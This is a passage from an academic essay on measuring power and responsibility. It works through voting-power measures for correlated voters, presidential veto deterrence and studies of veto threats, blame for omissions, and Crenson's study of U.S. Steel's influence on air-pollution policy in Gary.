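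- Whatever voter 3 does, the other two agree and settle the matter. Her measure is 0.

The calculation for a yes vote mirrors this one in each case. If all three voted independently, each would have an expected causal effect of 1/2, which is also her Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Bovens and Beisbart prove that the two measures are always equal when votes are independent and equally likely to go either way. In their version of the example, the voters are named after three US Supreme Court justices. Thomas votes as Scalia does nine times in ten, and Ginsburg votes independently. The expected causal effects are then 0.9 for Scalia, 0.5 for Thomas and 0.1 for Ginsburg.

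We can compare these figures with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for a unanimous yes vote in the committee where voter 2 always copies.

| Voter | Expected effect, with copying | Expected effect, all independent | Degree of responsibility for the unanimous yes vote, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leader) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 (copies voter 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 (independent) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

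Voter 3's degree of responsibility is 1/2 because her vote becomes critical after one change, if voter 2 votes no while voter 1 still votes yes. But voter 2 never does that, so voter 3 has some responsibility for the outcome but no power to change the result of any vote this committee will hold. We could rule out voter 2's defection as an unreasonable contingency, as Chockler and Halpern rule out a miss by a perfectly accurate thrower, and voter 3's degree of responsibility would drop to 0. But we would need to know how voter 2 behaves at other meetings, which we can't learn from the one unanimous vote.

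Voter 2 gets 1/2 because she might break with voter 1, while voter 3 gets 0 because voter 2 never will. This is odd, but I think the measure is consistent, since a person's power depends on what would happen if *she* chose differently while others behaved as they are disposed to. But the measure assumes that voter 2 has a choice. Bovens and Beisbart change her vote as if by a miracle, a device they take from David Lewis, and the arithmetic is the same whether she copies voter 1 out of admiration or because she physically cannot do otherwise. In the second case, 1/2 would overstate what she is able to do.

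### Leaders, followers and people who agree

Suppose voters 1 and 2 always vote alike because they share political views, and neither influences the other. Voter 2 would then no longer follow if voter 1 changed her vote, so voter 1's measure drops from 1 to 1/2. Voter 2's measure stays at 1/2 and voter 3's at 0. The voting records would look the same as before, so we cannot tell from them whether voter 1's measure is 1 or 1/2, however many meetings we observe.

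Bovens and Beisbart suggest two kinds of further evidence. One is the order of voting, since Scalia cannot be copying Thomas if Thomas always votes after him. The other is an experiment in which Scalia changes his vote, to see whether Thomas changes his. The experiment would produce the kind of vote that the ordinary record lacks.

In a case due to the mathematician George Wilmers, five people decide by majority and at least four of them always agree. The twelve combinations of votes that allow this are equally likely, and again nobody is ever critical. Bovens and Beisbart suppose that the first voter influences the other four, the second influences the remaining three, and so on. The measures for the five voters, in order, are then 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The fourth figure is less secure than the others because it depends on combinations of votes that have probability zero. A different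 order of influence would give a different ranking, even with the same probabilities.

The measure can also give a high value to people who never act on their own initiative. Suppose voters 2 and 3 dislike voter 1 so much that they always vote against her. Voter 1 then scores −1, because switching her vote reliably moves the result in the opposite direction. Voters 2 and 3 each score 1, because either could reverse every two-to-one result by switching, even though voter 1's vote completely determines theirs. Bovens and Beisbart defend these scores on the grounds that their measure is "about what voters could do, not about what they do".

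A later draft, *How to make a difference* (Beisbart and Bovens 2009), separates the power someone has on one occasion from her generic power, which is an average over occasions. If the copying committee votes no unanimously, voter 1 has power 1 on that occasion, because voter 2 would have voted yes if she had. Voters 2 and 3 each have 0. Voter 2's average of 1/2 comes entirely from occasions when voter 3 disagrees with her. So even someone who knew exactly who influenced whom could not infer voter 2's generic power from the unanimous vote.

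One objection is that voting power ought to mean the power that comes with a vote under the rules, and that being an opinion leader is something else. Bovens and Beisbart reply that casting a vote can itself sway other people. Where ballots are secret, a leader's stated intention sways them, and one could measure the effect of that intention instead. They doubt that one can neatly separate the voting rule from the social processes behind the votes. Someone drafting a constitution has good reason to try, but a lobbyist doesn't, because she wants to know that winning over voter 1 will also win over voter 2.

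### Credit for votes that were not needed

Arash Abizadeh thinks the trouble begins earlier, with the assumption that exercising power means making a difference. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh's short summary of a 2022 article, describes a council in which a proposal passes only if Party 1 and at least one other party vote yes. All three parties vote no. None of them could have changed the result alone, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped bring it about.

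Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, makes the same argument about killing. Three small assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim tied up in the trunk. Any two could have done it, but none could have done it alone. Each push still passes the NESS test, and Abizadeh concludes that each assassin has exercised power effectively, together with the others. He thinks Dahl's formula, on which A gets B to do something that B "would not otherwise do", leaves out this kind of power.

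He also argues that one can exercise power effectively without being a cause at all. In one case, an assassin shoots an apparently sleeping man at 3 a.m. to make sure that he is dead by sunrise, unaware that someone else killed him at 2:30. In another, an assassin watches a rival at work, intending to shoot only if the rival fails. The rival succeeds, so the watcher does not shoot. Abizadeh says that both assassins ensured the death and so "effected" it, meaning that they accomplished what they wanted, though neither caused it. He admits that this use of "effect" is a stipulation, and a reader may doubt that shooting a corpse is an effective use of power. But the watcher did have the power to see that the man died, even though he would not appear in a record of what caused the death.

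The Recursive Measure, which Abizadeh developed with the mathematician Adrian Vetta, applies partial efficacy to voting. This is the measure that earlier gave each voter 2/3 for a 3–0 vote, by averaging her scores over the single defections that leave the result unchanged. Voters on the losing side get 0. When Abizadeh's three parties all vote no, Party 1 gets 2/3, because it becomes critical if either of the others switches. The other two get 1/3 each, because they become critical only if Party 1 switches. A voter's power is her expected score, with each combination of votes weighted by its probability.

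Abizadeh and Vetta defend the measure partly by proving that it meets postulates that any reasonable measure of voting power should meet. One is that relabelling the voters doesn't change anyone's power. Another is that a voter has no power if and only if she is not critical in any combination. Others concern dominance, donated votes, the power of blocs and quarrels between voters.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* compares the Recursive Measure with the classic measures, using five postulates about voters who can veto a result. Two of these, a weak and a strong version, limit how far the power of a bloc containing a blocker can exceed the combined power of its members. Two more set a minimum for a blocker's power, and the fifth concerns what happens when a rule gains an extra blocker. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails the first four. For example, under a unanimity rule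 with ten voters, each voter can block any proposal alone but has a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of only 1/512, since her vote changes the result only when the other nine vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a given voter secures the result when voters join the yes side one by one, fails the strong bloc postulate and the added-blocker postulate. The Recursive Measure satisfies all five.

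This is an advantage for comparing voting rules. But the postulates concern only the power that the rules confer, and Abizadeh's most striking claim for the measure is about people whose votes are correlated. For the copying committee, with the actual probabilities, the measure assigns 5/6 to both the leader and the copier and 1/3 to voter 3. It does not reflect who follows whom, and it assigns voter 3 some power even though she can never change a result.

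### Is there power in numbers?

Abizadeh would accept that the copier has more power than voter 3, because he thinks people gain power when others are disposed to vote the same way, even others they have no influence over. On his view, this explains what is wrong with being in a permanent minority. Black voters in the United States and French speakers in Canada would have less voting power than their fellow citizens if their votes merely carried equal weight.

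Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, reply that the argument varies the votes in the wrong way. In their central example, 2,000,001 white voters vote yes to white supremacy in every plebiscite and 1,000,000 black voters vote no. No individual is ever critical. By the Recursive Measure, a white voter scores about 3/4 for voting yes, as one of 2,000,001 winners, and would score 0 for voting no. A black voter scores 0 for voting no, but would score almost the same as a white voter for voting yes, as one of 2,000,002 winners. Each of them has one action that scores about 3/4 and one that scores 0, so by this measure there is hardly any inequality between them.

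To find an inequality, one has to suppose that if a white voter had voted no, the other white voters would have too. He doesn't influence them, so this could be true only if whatever shaped his preferences had been different and had changed theirs as well. Philosophers call such a conditional *backtracking*, because it involves a change in the history leading up to an action as well as in the action itself. Averaging over complete combinations of votes has the same effect. In most of the combinations in which he votes no, the other white voters do too, so averaging amounts to assuming that they would vote as he does, whichever way he voted.

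Ingham and Kolodny think that backtracking has no place in judgements of power. Suppose Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Backtracking implies that if he hadn't prayed, there would have been no forecast of rain and probably no rain, so Jones would have power over the weather. Or suppose a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, and nobody votes for it. The nearest history in which one worker votes yes may be one in which the boss never made the threat, so that all the others vote yes too and the union wins. It would be wrong to conclude that she therefore has the power to bring in the union with her colleagues' help.

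If we hold the other votes fixed, a voter who is usually in the minority can even have higher expected efficacy than one who is usually in the majority. Ingham and Kolodny describe five people who decide by majority. Whenever voter 1 supports a proposal, voters 4 and 5 oppose it, while voters 2 and 3 both side with voter 1 with probability *p* and both vote against her otherwise. When voter 1 opposes a proposal, everyone's vote is reversed. With *p* = 0.3, voter 1 is in the minority 70% of the time. Suppose she supports the proposal. Using Abizadeh's scores (1 for a bare majority of three, 3/4 for a majority of four and 3/5 for unanimity), her expected efficacy is 0.30 if she votes yes and 0.72 if she votes no. For voter 5, who is usually in the majority, the figures are 0.225 and 0.525. Both of voter 1's figures are higher whenever *p* is above 3/23, because she can more often change the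 outcome.

A similar point applies to the copying committee. When voters 1 and 2 merely share opinions, each has an expected effect of 1/2 and voter 3 has 0. Belonging to the majority therefore seems to help, but only because this majority is so small that one defection could defeat it. In a majority of a million, no single defection would change the result.

To keep his thesis from applying too widely, Abizadeh defines a persistent minority by its members' position in a social structure, such as one based on language, race or class, and not by their preferences. Otherwise democratic equality would seem to require compensating libertarians and Bolsheviks for being outnumbered. Ingham and Kolodny doubt that the restriction is justified. If Bolsheviks always follow their party leaders and a larger group always votes the other way, then a Bolshevik who voted differently would be following new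 instructions, and the majority would have switched sides too. This backtracking is no less plausible here than in the racial case.

Ingham and Kolodny also point to a strange consequence of the view that citizens ought to have this sort of power equally. Three voters who always vote as a block have equal power. If one of them starts thinking for himself, his power by the Recursive Measure falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the others' rises to 5/6. Ingham and Kolodny use a lower score for unanimous votes, but the changes go in the same direction. If equality of this power mattered, he would have a reason not to form independent opinions.

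An argument in Abizadeh's 2025 article could serve as a reply. Abizadeh describes a small-business owner who cannot leave his jurisdiction because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of similar owners can leave, and the government keeps taxes low to stop them from going. Neither the owner's actions nor his preferences help cause the low taxes. Abizadeh nevertheless counts them as a result of the owner's power, because they vary with what he wants. If small businesses came to need educated workers and their owners therefore preferred higher taxes to pay for schools, taxes would rise. Abizadeh contrasts the owner with someone who enjoys clean tap water but would still get water if she came to prefer kombucha, and who therefore benefits from the system without having power over it.

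But the contrast seems to depend on the same kind of backtracking. If the immobile owner alone changed his mind about taxes, the government would still keep them low, just as the taps would still run with water. Taxes follow his preferences only if we change the economic conditions that shape every owner's preferences. The case will convince someone who already accepts backtracking, but it gives Ingham and Kolodny no new reason to do so.

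Their criticism still allows the minority to complain that its members lose every time and that the resulting policies may oppress them. The white majority also has more power *as a group*, since the proposal would have failed if all its members had voted no. That claim needs no backtracking, because it concerns what the group could do by acting differently. Ingham and Kolodny also suggest a way to keep averages without backtracking. For each situation a voter might face, such as a union vote with or without the boss's threat, they would work out what she could achieve by changing her own vote, then weight the results by how likely each situation is.

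Such an average can be a good measure of power, but it depends mostly on events that never happened. Suppose the copying committee meets only once and votes yes unanimously. Voter 1's measure of 1 depends on a no vote she didn't cast and on the no vote voter 2 would have cast in response. Voter 2's measure of 1/2 depends on a disagreement with voter 3 that never arose. Without these hypothetical votes, we would know only that three people voted yes. We couldn't tell which one was the leader, which was the copier, and which had a vote that could not have mattered.

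## A veto that is never cast

The votes that never took place in the copying committee mattered only for measuring the members' power. But an act that never takes place can also change what people do, if they expect it and want to avoid it. The American president's veto is a well-studied example. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron distinguishes the veto power, which the Constitution gives to every president, from actual vetoes, which are rare. Congress may soften a bill to avoid a veto, and if that works, a count of vetoes won't include the case.

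### What the right to veto changes

Political scientists usually model the veto as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, following work by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978. Suppose policies lie on a line. The legislature wants 0, the president wants 6, and existing policy is 10. Each side prefers policies closer to what it wants. The legislature passes a bill, which the president signs or vetoes. If he vetoes it, policy stays at 10. We assume for now that the legislature cannot override him.

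Existing policy is at 10, which is 4 away from the president's ideal of 6, so he will sign any bill from 2 to 10 (assuming he signs when indifferent). The legislature passes 2, the acceptable bill closest to its own ideal of 0, and he does not veto it. If he had no right to veto, the legislature would pass 0, so the right has moved policy by 2 without his using it. He is no better off than under existing policy, since 2 and 10 are equally far from 6, but he would have been worse off at 0.

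Now suppose the president wants 1. He would sign anything from −8 to 10, so the legislature passes 0, just as it would if he had no veto. He could still veto the bill and keep policy at 10, but having that right doesn't change the outcome. More generally, if the president wants some policy *p* between 0 and 10, the legislature passes 2*p* − 10 or 0, whichever is higher. The right changes the outcome only if *p* is above 5.

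Neither of these presidents vetoes anything. For a veto to occur in this model, the legislature must misjudge the president or take a risk. If he wants 6 but the legislature thinks he wants 1, it passes 0, he vetoes the bill, and policy stays at 10. The legislature would have done much better by passing 2.

| Situation | President wants | Legislature thinks he wants | Bill | Final policy | Policy without the right | President's causal share |
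|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used | 6 | 1 | 0, vetoed | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Power unused but effective | 6 | 6 | 2, signed | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Power unused and without effect | 1 | 1 | 0, signed | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The president has the same power in every row. He can keep policy at 10 whatever the legislature passes, which Coleman called power to prevent action. The last column applies Braham and van Hees's index to the final policy. A veto is enough to keep policy at 10, so a president who vetoes gets the whole share. A new law needs both a bill and a signature, so a president who signs gets 1/2 and the legislature gets the rest. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 in every row. Neither figure shows whether the president's veto right changed the law.

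Counting vetoes would be even more misleading. Suppose the legislature thinks there is a probability *r* that the president wants 6, and that otherwise he wants 1. He will sign a bill at 2 in either case, which leaves policy 2 away from what the legislature wants. A bill at 0 gives the legislature exactly what it wants if he signs it, but leaves policy 10 away if he vetoes it, so the expected distance is 10*r*. The legislature will therefore risk 0 whenever *r* is below 1/5. A president who really wants 6 will have to veto bills until *r* rises above 1/5, when the legislature starts sending bills at 2 and he no longer has a reason to veto them.

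Real presidents also face the possibility that two-thirds of each chamber will override a veto. Suppose the legislators whose votes would decide an override want 5.5. They prefer anything above 1 to existing policy, so the legislature can pass 1 and override the president if he vetoes it. His veto then makes no difference, but the legislature still had to move from 0 to 1 to win those votes because he could veto the bill. Successful overrides are uncommon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020), presidents had issued 2,580 vetoes by the end of 2019, and Congress had overridden 111.

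### A causal model of deterrence

The president who wants 6 and signs a bill at 2 has influenced the legislature by deterrence. We can describe this with a causal model of four variables.

- R is 1 if the president has the right to veto and 0 if he doesn't.
- E is 1 if the legislature expects him to veto any bill below 2. It knows what he wants, so E = R.
- B is the content of the bill. B = 2 if E = 1, and B = 0 otherwise.
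- V is 1 if he vetoes the bill, which he does if R = 1 and B is below 2.

In the actual case, R = 1, E = 1, B = 2 and V = 0. No veto occurred, so vetoing caused nothing and its degree of responsibility is 0. The right to veto, however, is a but-for cause of the bill's content, because if we set R to 0, the legislature expects no veto and passes a bill at 0. The right therefore has degree of responsibility 1 for the bill being at 2.

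The president signed the bill after the legislature had settled its content, so his signature helped make it law but did not cause that content. A list of his acts would show only that he helped enact a policy 4 away from the one he wanted, not that the policy would have been 6 away if he had lacked the power to veto.

This model gives good support to the weak thesis, but it does not show that we can replace talk of power with talk of causes, as the strong thesis claims. Causal attribution does seem to handle deterrence well, since it identifies the right to veto as a cause and gives it the highest possible score, R = 1. But that score just means that the president is able to veto the bill, and whoever built the model had to include this power as a variable first, as with the arsonist's matches.

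Even with that variable included, its degree of responsibility doesn't measure the president's power. If the president wants 1, the legislature passes 0 whether or not he has the right to veto, so the right is not a cause of the bill's content and its degree of responsibility is 0. We know he has the right only because we set the value of R at the start. The degree can also fall while his power stays the same. Suppose the courts would strike down any law below 2, and the legislature knows this. It would then pass 2 even if the president had no veto. The right's degree of responsibility drops to 1/2 because one other fact would have to change before the bill depended on it.

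The defender could drop R and begin with E, since an expectation is an ordinary fact about what legislators think. The expectation explains the bill, but it may be false. A robber with an unloaded gun can't shoot anyone, but he gets the money because the bank clerk expects to be shot. And a legislature that expected no veto would pass a bill at 0 even if the president could veto it. So we can't tell whether the president had the power just from what the legislature expected. The same is true without a formal veto, as when city officials shelve a measure because they expect a large employer to object.

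### What studies of veto threats measure

Setting R to 0 is easy in theory, but every American president has had the veto, so nobody can observe what Congress would have passed without it. Cameron calls this the problem of "no institutional variation". Comparing bills passed when one party controls both Congress and the presidency with bills passed when control is divided doesn't isolate the veto's effect, because the president's legislative programme also differs between the two. If a Democratic president helps a Democratic Congress to pass more left-wing bills than it otherwise would, replacing him with a Republican both removes that help and adds the risk of a veto. Attributing the whole difference to the veto would then exaggerate its effect.

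*Gubernatorial Veto Powers and the Size of Legislative Coalitions* (2015) recounts how the drafters of state constitutions first fought over whether to have a veto at all and then settled on different versions. Cameron thinks students of the veto have made too little use of comparisons between states.

Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed, though the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills under divided government. Vetoes could have been rare because the veto power was weak, or because it was strong and Congress usually avoided passing bills that it correctly expected the president to veto.

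Many researchers have therefore turned to threats. A chapter of Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) begins with the puzzle of why a threat should matter when it is just words. One answer, from a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, is that threats give Congress information about what the president will accept, and they work even though some are bluffs. In the example above, a president who wants 4 would sign a bill at 0 but would rather have 2, so he has a reason to threaten a veto he does not intend to cast. If more than one in five of the presidents who would make such a threat really want 6, the legislature does better to pass 2.

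*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann 2000) looked for the effects of veto threats on 443 bills from the Truman to the George H. W. Bush administrations. Of these, 162 had been vetoed and 281 were a sample of signed bills, with minor legislation left out. Coders searched presidential papers, legislative histories and newspapers for threats. They noted which parts of each bill the president had objected to, then checked whether Congress had changed those parts after the threat. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of the bills. Congress met all their objections on 10, made some concessions on 63 and none on 33.

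Congress conceded nothing on 33 of the bills, and presidents vetoed all of them. The sample heavily overrepresents vetoed bills, so the raw figures make threats look less effective than they were. The weighted estimates imply that Congress conceded nothing on only about one in nine threatened bills.

The same data count against a rival explanation, that a threat works by committing the president, who would be penalized for backing down. If that were right, he should never sign a bill that meets only some of his objections. By the weighted estimate, he did so with 53% of the bills he had threatened to veto. Threats seem to work mostly by changing what Congress expects, which is E in the causal model.

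Cameron and colleagues infer the effect of a threat from what Congress did to a bill afterwards. This is reasonable, but Congress might have made some of the concessions anyway. The sample also leaves out bills that never passed, including any that failed because of a threat. *Veto Bargaining* also compares successive versions of bills that Congress passed again after a veto. Existing policy is the same for each version, so if the dividing line between yes and no voters moves towards the president, the bill has presumably moved that way too. Such shifts were common, but they followed actual vetoes rather than threats alone.

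Hassell and Kernell (2016), in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders*, have a better comparison group. They studied the riders, or extra provisions, that Congress attached to annual spending bills between 1985 and 2008. Their summary, *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills* (2016), gives a sample of 989 riders, only some of which drew veto threats. Controlling for other factors, they estimate that a threat raises the chance that Congress removes a rider before final passage from 18% to 58%, even though carrying out the threat would mean vetoing a spending bill that the government needs. Threats had little or no effect in the House, but in the Senate they made filibusters more likely and increased the chance that senators would remove the rider.

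The design uses the unthreatened riders to estimate what would have happened to the threatened ones if the president had said nothing. Its weakness is that presidents choose which riders to threaten. The estimate will be too high if they concentrate on fights they expect to win, and too low if they concentrate on the riders Congress is most determined to keep. The controls help only with differences the researchers could measure.

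Guenther and Kernell (2021), in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, found a similar effect outside spending bills. Of 844 bills that presidents threatened between 1985 and 2016, 186 reached the president's desk, and he signed 133 of them. Congress removed about half of the provisions that the threats targeted, and a far smaller share of comparable provisions that drew no threat. The threats' effect on the bills that never reached the president is less clear. More than three-quarters of the threatened bills failed, but so did 58% of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber.

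All of these studies compare what presidents achieved when they threatened a veto with what they achieved when they didn't. Every president in the comparison had a veto, so in the causal model E varies while R is always 1. The rise from 18% to 58% therefore estimates the effect of threatening a veto, given that the president has one. The effect of having the veto could be larger, because members of Congress may have written the unthreatened riders with the president's objections in mind, and a rider that nobody bothered to propose appears in neither group.

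The number of threats is no better a measure of the power. George W. Bush had the same constitutional power throughout his presidency, but by the Congressional Research Service's count, his administration issued 12 written veto threats against bills other than spending bills in its first six years and 107 in its last two, after the Democrats had won control of both chambers.

### Omissions and the silent officer

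In the causal shares so far, signing has counted as something the president does. But he can also let a bill become law by doing nothing. Under the Constitution, he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned, in which case it dies (a pocket veto). Nobody else in the country signed the bill either, but it would be odd to count them all as causes of what happened to it.

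Braham and van Hees show how an omission gets a causal share with a case in which one officer orders a wrongful execution and a superior who could have forbidden it stays silent. Military rules require the soldiers to obey the highest-ranking officer if orders conflict, and everyone knows that they will. The order and the silence are together sufficient for the execution, and each is necessary, so each officer has a causal share of 1/2. Braham and van Hees still think the senior officer is clearly more responsible, because he had the authority to prevent the execution.

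His authority also explains why his silence has a causal share. Suppose a private was standing beside him and also said nothing. The soldiers would still have fired if the private had objected, so the private's silence was not a cause and has a share of 0. Since the two men behaved in the same way, we can tell which silence was a cause only because we know whom the soldiers would have obeyed.

The soldiers get no share, although they fired the shots. Braham and van Hees assume that the soldiers will obey, which makes them part of the mechanism that carries out the order. If we assumed that they could refuse, we would have to treat their obedience as further actions and recalculate the shares.

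In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss a harder problem, which they take from the philosopher Helen Beebee. Someone promises to water a friend's plant but doesn't, and it dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so the reasoning that makes the promiser's omission a cause seems to make the Queen's omission one too. Braham and van Hees solve this by analysing the case as a game whose only players are the plant's owner and the person who made the promise. They acknowledge that choosing the game is "not an innocuous choice", since it determines whose behaviour we appraise.

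A game also specifies "who can do what, when, and to what effect", so anyone who sets one up has to decide what each player can do. Braham and van Hees say that a person's conduct can be a causal factor only if she had an alternative. In their framework, then, we need to know something about people's powers before we can say which of their omissions were causes.

Norms such as promises help us choose among the people who could have acted, but they don't make ability irrelevant. The Queen could presumably have watered the plant, but nobody expected her to, which is a good reason to think that ability isn't enough. But suppose the person who promised to water it spent the whole week unconscious in hospital after an accident. The promise still stands, yet we would blame the accident for the plant's death rather than any omission of hers.

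In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) disagree about how far this search for people who could have acted should go, though a list of past actions would not settle the matter for either of them. They discuss poor and racially oppressed Americans who can't get decent, affordable housing. Lukes speaks of power where particular people or institutions could have made a difference by acting otherwise, including officials who follow routine and never notice the problem. Hayward objects that the housing market may constrain people severely even if no such agent is responsible. She thinks students of power should study these constraints when they are unequal and can be remedied.

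### Does blame require power?

Morriss holds that power is necessary but not sufficient for blame. Braham and van Hees quote his conclusion that "if you didn't have the power, you are blameless," but reject it because of cases like the smaller polluting firm. They hold that power is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility.

However, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* includes a condition about what the agent was able to do. A person is responsible for an outcome if and only if she chose her conduct autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The small firm can meet the last condition because it could have kept its toxin out of the river, even though the fish would still have died. So Braham and van Hees do require power over one's own conduct, but not power over the outcome.

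Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness further narrows the disagreement. Given how much the larger firm dumped, the smaller one lacked the ableness to save the fish. But it had an ability that would have been decisive in other circumstances, for example if the larger firm had dumped only half a litre. The smaller firm may therefore satisfy Morriss's condition if the condition requires only ability. If it requires ableness, Braham and van Hees's objection is strong, because the condition then excuses the firm.

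*Degrees of Causation* suggests that voter C might be to blame for supporting a harmful proposal even though C's vote turned out not to be a cause. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* sets a stricter standard. It requires conduct to be a causal factor, so C is not responsible for the outcome. A plausible reply to this difficulty is that C is to blame for the vote but not for the result.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a well-known objection to the idea that responsibility requires any power to do otherwise. In one version, Jones is deciding how to vote. Without his knowledge, Black has put a device in his head that will make him vote for Black's candidate if he shows any sign of choosing someone else. Jones votes for that candidate of his own accord, and the device does nothing. He could not have voted differently, yet he seems fully responsible for his vote. Defenders of the requirement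 often reply that Jones could at least have begun to choose someone else, in which case the vote would not have been his own doing. In the published version of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees argue that their theory can also assign responsibility in this case. They rely on "avoidance potential", a precise version of the idea that we could reasonably have demanded that the agent act otherwise.

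Black resembles the president who wants 1. He can override Jones's choice, but Jones chooses what Black wants, so Black's device is not among the causes of the vote. The device still determines what Jones was able to do, which is why philosophers disagree about whether Jones needed an alternative to be responsible.

The president who wanted 6 and signed a bill at 2 has a more ordinary defence. Suppose the law at 2 harms people whom a law at 6 would have protected. His signature has degree of responsibility 1 for the law, and he could have refused to sign. But refusing would have left policy at 10, and he could not have brought it to 6. Whether he was wrong to sign depends on how people would have fared at 10, the only other policy he had the power to secure.

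## U.S. Steel in Gary: influence without taking part

The Constitution gives the president his veto, so researchers know he has it even if he never uses it. Most power has no such legal basis, so researchers who suspect that a company has power must look for other evidence. Matthew Crenson did this in a well-known study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, where U.S. Steel, the dominant employer, influenced the law while taking almost no part in local politics. Crenson was arguing against Robert Dahl, whose method for studying power in New Haven, Connecticut, came close to counting causes.

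### Counting wins in New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl tested the claim that a small elite ran New Haven. He examined what people had done in three areas of policy (urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations), whereas other researchers had looked for elites by asking who had a reputation for power. For each decision, as Lukes recounts in *Power: A Radical View*, Dahl noted who had initiated the proposal that was adopted, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and who had made proposals that were turned down. He counted the first two as successes and the third as a defeat. The most influential participants were those with the largest share of all the successes.

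Suppose a mayor gets six proposals adopted, a business association gets two adopted and blocks another, and a teachers' union gets one adopted and loses four. Counting the block, there are ten successes, so the mayor has 60% of the influence, the association 30% and the union 10%.

These figures resemble Braham and van Hees's causal shares. Both add up to a fixed total, and only people who did something get a share. Someone who proposed a successful plan or blocked a rival one was usually a but-for cause of the result. Dahl's tally is cruder because it credits the initiator with a success that may have needed many people's support.

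Dahl found that different people prevailed in different areas, and concluded that no single elite governed New Haven. The sociologist G. William Domhoff summarises Dahl as finding that, in politics, the mayor and his aides started new programmes and then sold them to the business community, Yale and the public. Dahl accepted that the city was unequal, but thought that no one group had all the resources that mattered, such as wealth, social standing and public office.

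Nelson Polsby, who defended the method, described power as a capacity to affect what others do, and thought direct conflict between people came closest to an experimental test of it. This is a better defence than equating power with winning, because it treats the tally as evidence of what people were able to do. But the test gives no result for people whom nobody challenged.

Dahl himself wrote that voters indirectly influence elected officials' decisions, because officials anticipate the next election. His tally could not count this influence. If a mayor drops an unpopular plan before proposing it, the voters score no success. Lukes points out that politicians can anticipate a company's wishes just as easily. If the mayor of New Haven softened a programme before taking it to the business community, the tally would still count it as his success.

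### Two steel cities

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

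East Chicago had several steel companies, while U.S. Steel dominated Gary, which it had built in the early twentieth century. According to Lukes's account of the study, the company's reputation for power long kept anyone from raising the issue of air pollution. The company then frustrated attempts to raise the issue for some years, and later influenced the content of the ordinance that the city finally passed. Activists could not get a clear position from its executives, who would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing. One activist recalled, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!"

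Lukes says that U.S. Steel did all this without acting or entering the political arena. Crenson himself makes a slightly weaker claim, that the company "seldom intervened directly" in the deliberations over pollution. Executives who meet activists, sympathise and promise nothing may also be following a deliberate tactic. Still, none of this would count as a success or a defeat in Dahl's tally, so the company would have no share of the influence over Gary's air, just like a resident who had never heard of the issue.

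It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to U.S. Steel, because Gary had a strong party organisation as well as a dominant company, and East Chicago had neither when it passed its ordinance. Four simple rules about what it takes to delay an ordinance fit what happened in both cities. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, they give the following degrees of responsibility for the delay in Gary.

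| What it takes to delay an ordinance | Company's reputation | Strong party |
|---|---|---|
| A company with a reputation for power | 1 | 0 |
| A strong party | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 |

We need evidence from other cities to choose between these rules. From interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, Crenson found that the pollution issue tended to do worse where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. A strong political party tended to hold the issue back too, since clean air benefits everyone a little and gives party leaders few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson's explanation is that such a party tries to bargain for industry's influence, presumably using pollution control as leverage.

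None of the four rules allows for this reversal. If it held in Gary, the strong party made an ordinance more likely, so the company's reputation is the better explanation for the delay. But cities where industry seems powerful may differ from other cities in other ways. Crenson also found that people tended to ignore dirty air where business development was a local concern, and residents of a one-company town have good reason to worry about business.

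A defender of the strong thesis could say that U.S. Steel's silence was a cause. If the company had endorsed an ordinance in 1950, Gary would probably have passed one, so its silence has degree of responsibility 1 for the lack of an ordinance that year. A Gary barber who said nothing about the smoke gets a score of 0, because his endorsement would have made no difference. Army rules settled whose silence mattered in the case of the silent officer, but in Gary someone has to find out whose endorsement would have mattered before calculating either score.

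### Getting one's way without acting

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in his *rule of anticipated reactions*. One person can affect another just through what he thinks she wants. He may change his plans to avoid a punishment she would never have carried out, and she may not know he did so. The causal model of the veto in the previous section formalizes the same idea.

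Herbert Simon defined power as one person's behaviour causing another's. Friedrich's rule is a problem for definitions like this because a powerful person may influence others without doing anything. In 1975 Jack Nagel dealt with this by replacing behaviour with preferences. On his definition, an actor has power over an outcome if her preferences about it cause or potentially cause it.

To apply this to Gary, we change only what U.S. Steel wants. Suppose its executives had wanted strict pollution controls and city officials had known it. If Gary would then have passed an ordinance sooner, the company's actual preference helped cause the delay. Under Nagel's definition, the company can therefore have had power without acting, which Dahl's tally could not show.

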